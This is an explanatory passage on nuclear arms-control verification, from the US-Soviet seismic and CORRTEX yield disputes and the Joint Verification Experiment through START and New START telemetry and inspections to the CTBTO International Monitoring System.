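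Cochran still expected the stations to help correct the bias, by recording American tests. A P wave loses as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as going the other way, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. If the Kazakh stations recorded a Nevada explosion more strongly than well-calibrated stations elsewhere did, the difference would indicate how little energy the rock under Kazakhstan absorbed. Cochran reported that the preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance, but gave no figures in the talk.

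In September 1987 the joint team fired three large chemical explosions near the Soviet site. Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban*, says they were meant to test the stations' sensitivity, study how well high-frequency waves travelled in the region, and compare chemical explosions with nuclear ones and earthquakes. The team knew the time and place of each blast, so it could calibrate the stations and the paths between them. It could not calibrate yields near 150 kilotons this way, because no chemical charge is close to that size.

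### Reciprocal work in Nevada

Soviet scientists had more trouble in the United States than the Americans had in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration required them to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred on-site measuring technique, before it would let them visit the proposed station sites. They declined, and their visas then limited them to seven days. Working in California, the two teams chose the three American sites using slides, rock samples and geological maps.

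After further delays over visas, a 15-member Soviet delegation came to the western desert in April 1988 with some of its own instruments. The team set off chemical charges of 10 or 15 tons in an experiment described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*. Soviet and American instruments at Deep Springs, California, detected a blast in Nevada's Black Rock Desert. A station 260 miles from the explosion also detected it, but one 430 miles away did not. The scientists concluded that Nevada's fractured rock limited detection of high-frequency waves to about 250 miles, compared with at least 400 miles in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union would therefore find a total test ban harder to monitor than the United States would.

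The scientists also argued that the results showed states could verify a ban on all nuclear tests, even tests in caverns. The results were weaker evidence than they claimed, because staff at the stations knew when and where to expect each blast, whereas a monitoring network would have to pick out an unannounced test from many earthquakes and industrial explosions.

The NRDC wanted a test ban, and its project had a political purpose from the start. Its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (Natural Resources Defense Council, 1986) gives the aim as demonstrating "that verification is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or ban. It also credits the project with helping to persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to withhold funding for a year from all but the smallest tests, a measure that Congress later dropped. The NRDC's broader conclusions should therefore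 be treated with caution, though university seismologists and their Soviet counterparts made the measurements.

### A crushed cable beside the bomb

To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a "satellite hole" about ten metres from the bomb's hole and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion sends out a shock wave, which crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock. Equipment at the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their reflections to measure how much cable is still intact. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a larger explosion. Analysts then estimate the yield with a formula fitted to past American tests.

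Small errors in geometry greatly affect the yield estimate. Van der Vink and Paine give an example for yields near 150 kilotons and a depth of about 700 metres, where a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. A hole that drifts from the vertical by less than a tenth of a degree would be enough to cause that one-metre error.

The steel canister around the bomb also causes errors. If the bomb sits at one end, energy rushes to the other, which can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Differences in the materials inside can add errors of 20 to 30%.

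Analysts also have to decide which few milliseconds of the recording to use. PILEDRIVER, an American test in granite, had a known yield of 62 kilotons. With a 4.5-millisecond window, estimates of its yield ranged from about 45 to 175 kilotons and averaged 110. With a 3.7-millisecond window, they averaged 60. Analysts knew which window to use because of earlier tests of similar size in similar rock, but the United States had no such experience in Kazakhstan.

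The administration called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement, although it infers yield from the movement of rock, as seismology does. Based on four experiments in Nevada, the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, provided the rock was of a kind already familiar from American tests. Officials often left out this condition in public. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that CORRTEX would not greatly improve on well-calibrated seismic methods.

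Soviet officials raised a more basic objection in 1987. They accepted that CORRTEX was useful to a state measuring its own tests, but said that a foreign team would depend on its host for information about the rock and the position of the bomb. If that information was unreliable, the uncertainty could be a factor of two or more. As Cochran summarised their position, CORRTEX would not work if the host was cheating, which was the case it was meant to guard against.

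### The Joint Verification Experiment

Weapons scientists from both countries joined the talks in Geneva in 1987 and proposed to settle the argument by experiment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the plan, which the two foreign ministers signed in Moscow in May 1988. Each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own site, and both countries would measure the yield of each explosion on site.

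The American explosion, KEARSARGE, was in Nevada on 17 August 1988. The Washington Post reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently from cables in two holes. The State Department insisted that the test had complied with the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that CORRTEX, the method the Americans favoured, had registered an American violation, while the distant Soviet seismometers that American specialists had dismissed had measured the planned 140 kilotons.

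If 140 kilotons was correct, CORRTEX's reading was 11 to 16% too high, well within its stated accuracy. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with any yield from about 125 to 212. The reading therefore did not reveal a violation, but CORRTEX alone could not have ruled one out. The seismic figure also needs caution. It came from TASS, the news agency of a government that favoured seismic methods, and Soviet analysts had received data on past American tests only two months earlier, which probably helped them calibrate their instruments. American officials at least agreed with TASS that the yield was below the limit.

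The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used records from four seismic stations within 750 kilometres of the site. It calculated a yield of 118 kilotons from the strength of the Lg waves, which avoid most of the bias problem. Another seismic estimate was 113 kilotons, about 4% lower. The 118-kiloton estimate, however, relied on a formula derived from tests in Nevada. Outsiders could not compare either estimate with the official on-site results because the US government kept those classified.

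On the day of the Soviet explosion, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). American scientists almost certainly had not finished analysing the new measurements by then, and one test in each country was too little evidence for that claim. The experiment did show that rival weapons laboratories could install instruments beside each other's bombs and obtain plausible readings, which nobody had done before.

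### Published yields and withheld ones

In September 1989 the Soviet journal *Atomnaya Energiya* published details of 96 underground explosions at Semipalatinsk from 1961 to 1972, including exact yields for 22 of them (Cochran, 1990, *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, submitted to the Senate). Seismometers in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the later explosions. Van der Vink and Paine plotted the strength of these waves against the published yields and found that all four points agreed to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX.

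The Soviet authors could not have altered the Norwegian recordings, so the comparison was a real check on the relative sizes of the explosions, but a poor one on their absolute yields. If the authors had understated every yield by 30%, the four points would still have fallen close to a line. The explosions also took place before the 150-kiloton limit came into force, so their published yields could not directly resolve the dispute over later tests.

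The US government could make a much better check because it had the yields that Moscow had declared in June 1988 for five past tests, and its own on-site measurement of the September explosion. Using that measurement and the strength of the seismic waves from each test, analysts could check whether the declared yields were too low. Cochran told the Senate that the evidence from ten Soviet tests, these six and four with published data, put the uncertainty of seismic estimates at about 15% when they included Lg waves recorded in the region. But he could not publish the data for the six, so outside seismologists could not test the claim.

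The NRDC and a lawyers' group requested the exchanged data under the Freedom of Information Act in July 1988. They sued in October, and the Department of Energy then refused the request because the documents were secret. The agreement for the joint experiment required each side to keep the information confidential unless the other consented to its release. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, argued that breaking this promise would make other governments less willing to trust the United States, and that publication would expose the talks to public pressure.

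Cochran, however, said that Victor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, had told him that the Soviet side suggested publishing the data and the Americans refused. In May 1991 Judge Gawthrop declined to rule for either side without a fuller record. He accepted that a court could not order diplomats to negotiate for Soviet consent. But he reasoned that if Moscow had already agreed to publication, there was no confidentiality left to protect, and the department had never argued in public that the data were inherently dangerous. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved.

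The evidence for Karpov's consent is Cochran's account of a conversation, and Cochran's organisation was suing for the data. Still, the department produced no evidence that the Soviet government objected. Both governments already had the documents, so continued secrecy mainly affected independent scientists and members of the public who wanted to check official claims about Soviet compliance.

### The 1990 protocol

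Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new Protocol to the treaty on 1 June 1990, and it came into force on 11 December. It allowed both the method the Americans preferred and the one the Soviets preferred. The verifying side's rights depended on the yield the testing side said it was planning.

| Planned yield | Rights of the verifying side |
|---|---|
| Over 50 kilotons | Measure the shock wave on site, record the test at designated seismic stations in the testing country, or both |
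| Over 35 kilotons | Inspect the site and take rock samples (above 50 kilotons, only if it does not measure the shock wave) |
| 35 kilotons or less | Normally none of these |

A state could have avoided on-site measurement by keeping its tests small. The protocol therefore provided that if a state held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side could still measure the shock wave from two of that year's largest tests. From the sixth year, it could measure one test in any year with none above 50 kilotons.

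The testing side had to give 200 days' notice of any test open to these checks, and the other side had 20 days to choose its methods. If it chose to measure the shock wave, it received a description of the rock and drawings of the canister's exterior at least 120 days before the test.

Many of the technical rules dealt with known weaknesses of CORRTEX. The host drilled the satellite hole, normally 11 metres from the bomb's hole, but the visitors could survey both holes with their own equipment. They could take home rock from up to ten depths and samples of the material that filled the holes. In a standard test, the canister could be no more than 12 metres long, and a dense plug at one end restricted the energy flowing out. The visitors could measure the outside of the canister and watch it continuously until workers had buried it.

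If the host wanted an unusual arrangement for a test above 50 kilotons, the visitors could demand a "reference test" with a standard layout between 300 metres and two kilometres away. They would measure the reference test's yield on site, then compare the seismic signals from the two explosions to estimate the yield of the unusual one. This let them calibrate their estimate against a yield they had measured themselves, whereas under the 1974 protocol they would have had only the host's figures.

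### What a host could still have staged

The Soviet government knew months in advance that foreigners would measure its 1988 explosion. It could choose a legal yield for that test, so the result was not direct evidence of whether earlier tests had been legal. But foreign stations had already recorded the earlier explosions, and Moscow could not change those recordings. The yield measured on site in 1988 helped American analysts interpret them.

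Even an accurate measurement could mislead if the host chose an unrepresentative location. Explosions of the same yield produced stronger P waves in the south-west of the Shagan River site than in the north-east. Analysts who calibrated their formula in the south-west could therefore underestimate a north-eastern test by about a third, and a 220-kiloton explosion might appear to be under the 150-kiloton limit. The 1974 protocol had called for the yields of two tests from each distinct area for this reason. Lg waves, which had helped to reveal the difference, offered some protection against this error.

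A host might also have tried to distort the cable's reading by arranging the contents of the canister in a particular way. The 1990 rules limited the canister's size and let visitors examine its exterior, but the design of the bomb inside remained secret. Using two methods helped because a trick that altered the shock wave a few metres away would probably have had much less effect on seismic waves hundreds of kilometres away, so the two estimates would have differed.

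The host also chose what yield to declare before a test. A state planning a 200-kiloton test could have declared 30 kilotons to avoid an inspection, but distant seismometers would have exposed a lie that large, even with an uncertainty factor of two. Declaring 49 kilotons for a 60-kiloton test would have been much harder to detect, but it would also have mattered less because both yields were far below the limit.

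### Trust or delay

Several participants thought personal contact was the experiment's most important result. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said getting to know American nuclear physicists had mattered more than developing the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of one of the Soviet weapons laboratories, recalled an American specialist saying he could no longer imagine the two countries going to war. These witnesses are sincere but not impartial, and friendly relations between weapons scientists are weak evidence that a yield figure is correct.

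The Soviet side's actions are more persuasive. It closed the NRDC's stations during its tests in 1987, but by September 1988 it was letting American officials install instruments beside a bomb. A year later, Mikhailov and two co-authors published the Semipalatinsk yields. Gorbachev's wider policy of openness may explain much of this, so not all of it can be credited to the joint experiment.

Critics thought the CORRTEX work served mainly to delay a complete test ban. The technique needs a cable in the ground before the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine cite White House officials who privately told *Scientific American* that they hoped the appearance of progress would draw attention away from supporters of a ban. They add that Soviet weapons scientists may have welcomed CORRTEX for the same reason. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow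 had gone along to avoid offending Washington while it sought agreements on strategic and conventional forces. The Russian geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, describe doubts about monitoring as both a reason for mutual distrust and a pretext for delay.

There is good evidence that some American officials intended to delay a test ban, but less evidence that the experiment itself delayed one. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban and would probably have refused to negotiate one even if CORRTEX had not existed. The NRDC called the insistence on CORRTEX a political tactic but still urged the Senate to ratify the treaties promptly. The Senate approved them unanimously in 1990.

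The new rights came too late to be used on Soviet tests. They applied only to explosions from 29 June 1991, 200 days after the treaty came into force. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990.

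## Missile flight data and declarations checked by inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union collected each other's missile test results for far longer than they exchanged nuclear yields. For decades, each side intercepted the other's telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. From 1994, a treaty also required them to hand over recordings of telemetry, list their long-range missiles and let each other's inspectors check the lists.

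### What a test flight reveals

Engineers put sensors in a test missile to learn how well it performs. They can rarely recover the sensors, so the missile transmits the readings as it flies, and a foreign listening post within range can record them too. The testing side needs the readings to be accurate, which is an unusual merit in evidence about a rival. To broadcast false readings, Soviet engineers would have had to send themselves the true ones some other way. American radars also tracked the missiles and might have shown that the readings were false.

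Acceleration is the most useful reading. Suppose a rocket stage with steady thrust burns 10 tonnes of fuel, and the acceleration from its thrust rises from 20 to 60 metres per second squared. Acceleration is thrust divided by mass, so the missile's mass must have fallen to a third. The 10 tonnes of fuel made up the other two thirds, so the mass fell from 15 tonnes to 5. An analyst who can estimate the weight of the empty stage can subtract it from the 5 tonnes to find roughly how much weight the missile was carrying, which arms control treaties call its throw-weight. Other readings show when each stage separated and when the missile released each re-entry vehicle, the heat-resistant casing around a warhead.

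### The argument over encryption

These details became legally important with SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979. It allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and a change of more than 5% in throw-weight could make a missile count as new. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two sides were to check the agreement by national technical means alone. But American monitors had noticed in 1978 that the Soviet Union was encrypting telemetry from some of its tests. Early in 1979, the United States lost two listening posts that had covered Soviet launches because of the revolution in Iran.

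The negotiators compromised by letting either side encrypt its telemetry except where this would impede verification of the treaty. Neither side could apply that rule without knowing which readings the other needed. Soviet officials asked the Americans to name them, but the Americans refused because the answer would have revealed what US listening posts could pick up and interpret. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, though both governments said they would respect it. In the January 1984 message to Congress that contained the charge about nuclear yields, Reagan also accused the Soviet Union of breaking the encryption rule.

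START avoided the problem by requiring each side to broadcast all the measurements it made on board during every flight test of a long-range ballistic missile (NTI, *START I Treaty*). It banned encryption, jamming and narrow radio beams that only the owner's stations could receive. It also normally barred each side from storing readings in a capsule and recovering them later.

The testing side then had 65 days to hand over its own records. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002), a revised edition of the 1991 text, lists them:

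- tapes of everything the missile had broadcast
- a description of the data format, without which a tape is only a stream of digits
- the names, positions and conversion factors of the readings needed to work out acceleration, stage separations and the release of re-entry vehicles
- an acceleration profile calculated by the testing side, with at least five values a second and a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared.

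Each side could buy the other's playback equipment, with training and spare parts. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the sender had 45 days to explain why or supply a better copy. The receiving side could compare the tape with whatever its own stations had recorded during the flight and recalculate the acceleration profile from the raw readings, so a forged tape would have had to match both the recordings and the profile.

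The ban had exceptions that let each side encrypt or encapsulate data on up to eleven flight tests a year. But a side could use encryption only on missiles it had retired, and on two tests a year of one type still in use. Even then, it could hide only data about the front section, after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. The sides also didn't have to explain readings broadcast from a re-entry vehicle, but to prevent abuse, the treaty banned sending data about the rocket stages from that vehicle. The negotiators had separated what they needed for counting and weighing from what they wanted to keep secret about warheads.

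The telemetry mattered because START counted warheads partly by flight tests. If a new type of missile had released eight re-entry vehicles in a test, every deployed missile of that type normally counted as carrying at least eight. The treaty also counted a release when a missile carried out the steps for releasing a re-entry vehicle without letting one go, and the telemetry recordings showed the commands for those steps.

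New START, in force from February 2011, greatly reduced this flow of data. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* gives the ceiling as five launches a year, with equal numbers from each side. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments settled practical questions, chose one launch per side in every annual decision from 2012 to 2019. The telemetry annex, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, banned encryption only on launches that the testing side was considering for exchange. On other launches, the testing side could conceal the signal by any method.

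The recordings also covered less of each flight. A 2012 agreement required data only up to the command to detach the dispenser, the small last stage that releases the re-entry vehicles, so the exchange no longer showed how many re-entry vehicles the missile released. The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), signed the same day, set out how each side should demonstrate new recording equipment.

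The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, objected that Moscow would probably share data from flights of its ageing missiles and withhold data on new ones. The rules allowed that, so an exchanged recording could be accurate and still provide little information about the missiles that worried the other side most. The loss was smaller than it looks because New START did not limit throw-weight, and it counted the re-entry vehicles actually mounted on missiles, which inspectors could check directly.

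### Lists, serial numbers and short-notice visits

START's inventory began with a baseline declaration listing missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations as of 1 September 1990. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check it. After that, each side reported changes, movements and eliminations through communication centres that had to acknowledge a message within an hour. START and New START also required regular updates of the full figures, every six months under New START.

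Mobile missiles were the hardest to count because the same missile could be seen in two places. START gave each mobile land-based missile a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. New START extended this to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. An inspector who finds a number that isn't on the list, or a missile at the wrong base, has caught an error without counting the whole force.

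Several other START provisions were meant to detect missiles missing from the list. Inspectors could watch the factories that made mobile missiles and count what came out, and they could visit suspect sites to look for secret assembly. Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites or use concealment that impeded them, with some exceptions for normal practice at missile bases. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display weapons in the open at chosen places. The host had to start the display within 12 hours of the request and continue it until 18 hours after the request. For road-mobile missiles, it had to open the shelter roofs.

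New START allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten of which were "Type One" inspections of bases with deployed weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how these worked at missile bases. The hosts declared how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile at the base carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted the re-entry vehicles on it. The inspectors named the base only after arriving in the country, and the hosts then had to restrict movements there, which left little time to correct a false declaration.

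The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide design details. Russian inspectors worried about the covers on Trident II, an American submarine missile, so the two sides agreed on an extra measurement. The hosts measured the gap between the top of the cover and the top of the third-stage motor twice, and the average had to be within three centimetres of 23 or 24 centimetres, depending on the type of cover. This confirmed that the cover was in the same position as in an earlier demonstration. The method was a low-tech procedure similar to an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed answer.

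### How much a random sample can catch

Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it can be enough to expose a large fraud. If a state declares N missiles, d of the entries are false and inspectors choose n different missiles at random, the chance that they pick at least one false entry is

P = 1 − [(N − d)/N] × [(N − d − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Each fraction is the chance that the next missile has a true entry, given that all the earlier ones did. The table applies the formula to a list of 400 missiles.

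| Missiles inspected | 1 false entry | 20 false entries | 100 false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 40% | 95% |
| 30 | 7.5% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A state that put extra warheads on a quarter of its missiles would almost certainly be caught within a year. If it did so on 20 missiles, it would have a better than even chance of escaping detection in the first year's ten inspections, but only a 6% chance over 50 inspections. It could hide a false entry for one missile for decades. That might be tolerable because a single overloaded missile changes very little. The Nixon administration could tolerate an occasional undetected nuclear test above the limit for the same reason.

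The formula assumes that inspectors choose freely what to inspect, that the hosts can't fix a false entry before the visit, and that a false entry is obvious on sight. It also covers only missiles on the list. If the state has left 20 missiles off, inspectors can look at all 400 listed missiles and find nothing wrong.

### Three declarations that left things out

Inspections of declared material can miss a secret weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to compare its reactor fuel with Iraq's declaration. They found the declared fuel, but Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at the same centre and at sites elsewhere.

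The IAEA learned the extent of this only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers and a defector helped direct them. It later emerged that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had also planned to take the safeguarded fuel for a bomb. The inspectors had correctly found that the fuel matched the declaration, but that could not guarantee what Iraq would do with it over the following six months. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors wider access.

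In North Korea, inspectors used measurements to find an omission that no list could have revealed. The government told the IAEA in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plutonium laboratory at Yongbyon and sent the dust for analysis.

The analysts could date the plutonium because one form of it, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. For every 100 atoms of plutonium-241 left, there are about 5 atoms of americium after one year, about 10 after two and about 16 after three. A single separation should have left dust of a single age, but the samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

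American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. The IAEA demanded access in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The dust had shown that the declaration was false, but not by how much. American intelligence thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, while North Korea still declared 90 grams. Inspectors would have needed the waste and the reactor's full operating history to settle the question. North Korea had probably allowed the swabs because it did not realise how much they could reveal, and another government might refuse them.

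The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, had no inspectors. From 1987 its members were supposed to exchange yearly declarations on subjects such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but nobody checked them and many governments sent nothing. The Soviet Union took part while running a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

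Reagan's 1984 charge about biological weapons had therefore been right, though part of the American case, about toxin attacks in South-East Asia, has not held up well. Much of the best evidence came from a scientist who defected in 1989. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose commercial secrets. The first objection has some merit, since a laboratory can make vaccines one month and weapons the next. But declarations that nobody checks seem unlikely to catch more cheats.

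### What a clean record proves

By contrast, the New START record looks excellent. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* counts 328 inspections and 21,727 notifications between February 2011 and the treaty's extension a decade later. In the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, American officials reported that each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011. Russia complained about how the United States had converted some launchers and bombers, but neither side publicly accused the other of large-scale false declarations.

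Clean inspections are good evidence against some kinds of cheating. In the example above, 50 clean inspections would reduce the odds that 20 of the 400 entries were false by a factor of about 16, but would barely change the odds that one was false. They would provide no evidence against missiles having been left off the list. That evidence has to come from satellites and other intelligence.

It's much harder to learn from such a record how well inspections would work against a determined cheat. If one state in twenty tries to cheat, 95% of states would have a clean record under perfect inspections and all of them would under useless ones, so observers who see mostly clean records can hardly tell the two apart. To measure a detection rate, they need known attempts to cheat, which are few and unrepresentative because they exclude the attempts that stayed secret.

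*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how intensive their checks were. START scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and they measure the checks a treaty provides for, not how much cheating those checks catch. The paper plausibly attributes the high scores to Washington and Moscow having equal reason, and equal power, to demand strict checks from each other. If so, the states under the strictest inspections already wanted the agreement to work, and it would be wrong to credit the inspections with all of the good behaviour.

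Inspections may still deserve some of the credit for the clean record. The State Department argues that the risk of exposure during a Type One inspection deterred false warhead declarations, though the record would look the same if no state had ever considered cheating.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987, also had strict inspections, but they ended in 2001 as planned. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations in return. As Mayhew and colleagues recount, the treaty's joint commission couldn't resolve the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Because the inspections had already ended, the case can't show whether they would have caught the missile.

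### Suspension, expiry and what remains

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* describes how talks on restarting them began in 2021 and failed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, citing problems with its own access to sites in the United States. It suspended the treaty on 28 February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

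Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits and, according to NTI's *Risky Business*, to keep announcing missile launches. But it stopped providing the six-monthly figures and the other notifications. The United States responded by withholding its own figures and, from June 2023, its notifications. The U.S. State Department (2023) called its countermeasures reversible if Russia returned to compliance. Telemetry exchange also ended because Russia refused to attend the commission that had to agree on it each year.

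The suspension was an unplanned test of how much the United States could learn about Russia's forces without declarations or inspections. In its January 2025 report, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024. It could not rule out that Russia was slightly over the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and thought that Russia "may have exceeded" it for parts of the year. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549.

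Satellites can detect silos and submarines, but they can't count the re-entry vehicles under a missile's nose cone. The department conceded that even inspections and new figures would not have removed all the uncertainty. A ten-missile sample cannot establish whether a force has 1,549 warheads or 1,560. Washington mainly lost the declared total, which had given its analysts a specific figure to test.

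The United States and Russia used the one extension that New START allowed in February 2021, prolonging the treaty by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). It expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting its main limits while the two sides negotiated a successor, but Donald Trump turned this down, as Daryl Kimball writes in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). That period ended in August. Kimball, who campaigns for disarmament and is harshly critical of the administration, wrote in December that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China.

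On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable, Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused to discuss cuts with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which may or may not signal a change. The joint statement included no steps towards limiting nuclear arsenals and did not revive flight data exchanges, declarations or inspections.

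## Shared seismic data and the International Monitoring System

China, Russia and the United States still exchange technical data through the International Monitoring System (IMS), which outlasted New START. The IMS is the worldwide network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Each country hosts seismometers and other sensors that send readings to Vienna, and each can examine the others' data. The treaty is not in force, but its organisation, CTBTO (2026), counted 307 of the 337 planned facilities as certified in February 2026.

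During the argument over the 150-kiloton limit, each government relied on its own instruments and doubted the other's figures. With the IMS, both sides of a dispute can look at the same recording. A dispute in 2026 showed how much a shared recording can settle. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on the evidence of one faint tremor.

### From sensor to bulletin

The network combines several technologies, because a nuclear explosion leaves different traces underground, underwater and in the air.

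| Facilities | Planned number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Ground motion, sent continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | Ground motion, sent when the data centre asks |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive dust in the air, and at 40 of them radioactive xenon gas |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
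| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Samples from the radionuclide stations |

According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study of the treaty's technical issues for the United States, the station sites were chosen to cover the globe, not to surround any particular country. Many stations are therefore in the countries that others most want to watch. Russia is due to host 32 facilities and China 12. The host country's institutes usually run the stations, but every station has to meet common technical requirements before the organisation certifies it and relies on its data.

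More than half of the primary stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over distances from a few hundred metres to tens of kilometres. A wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different time, and these differences show which direction it came from. Adding the recordings together also strengthens the signal relative to the background noise. In theory the gain is the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of 16 could detect a signal about a quarter as strong as a single seismometer needs, but the gain is smaller in practice. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) explains this and the processing that follows.

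The recordings travel by satellite to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there compares the average strength of ground motion over a short period with the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a set level. A second program searches for a place and time that would explain detections at several stations. After three automatic rounds, analysts correct the resulting list, remove false events and look for missed ones. They publish the result as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. About 60% of its events start from the automatic list, and analysts find the rest.

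An event normally needs clear signals at three or more primary stations to enter the bulletin, so the smallest events are missing. For a large area around western China, the bulletin contains over 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025, but Kitov estimates that it is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

Every signatory can receive the raw data in near real time, along with the bulletins, and keep its own copy. A small country with no spy satellites can therefore get the same recordings as the United States. The organisation encrypts and authenticates the data to guard against tampering.

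The organisation detects and locates events, but the treaty leaves states to decide what each event was. The data centre can screen out events that look like ordinary earthquakes and advise governments that ask for help, but it has no power to announce that a country has tested a bomb. Governments may also use other evidence, including their own intelligence. This arrangement probably made the network easier to accept, since no government had to let officials in Vienna judge its conduct. It also means that nobody has recognised authority to settle a dispute about what caused a signal.

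The National Research Council's committee thought American national technical means were better than the IMS, but noted that secrecy limits their use in diplomacy. The committee valued the IMS partly because it provides shared data for discussing a suspected violation when the United States does not want to reveal its own.

Scientists worked out most of this system before the treaty existed. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. Frode Ringdal, who later measured the Shagan River explosions from Norway, became its scientific secretary. In its first large trial, in 1984, about 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged basic measurements such as arrival times and wave heights. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings. In 1995 the group began running a single data centre near Washington that received data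 from stations continuously, and the treaty's negotiators used this arrangement as their model. To run the trials, the participants had to settle on formats and procedures while their governments could not agree on whether to ban testing.

### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times, all at the same mountain site. The first test, in October 2006, had a yield below one kiloton, and the IMS was only partly built, but more than 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that matched a release from North Korea. The sixth test, in September 2017, was far larger. *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the US Geological Survey registered it at magnitude 6.3.

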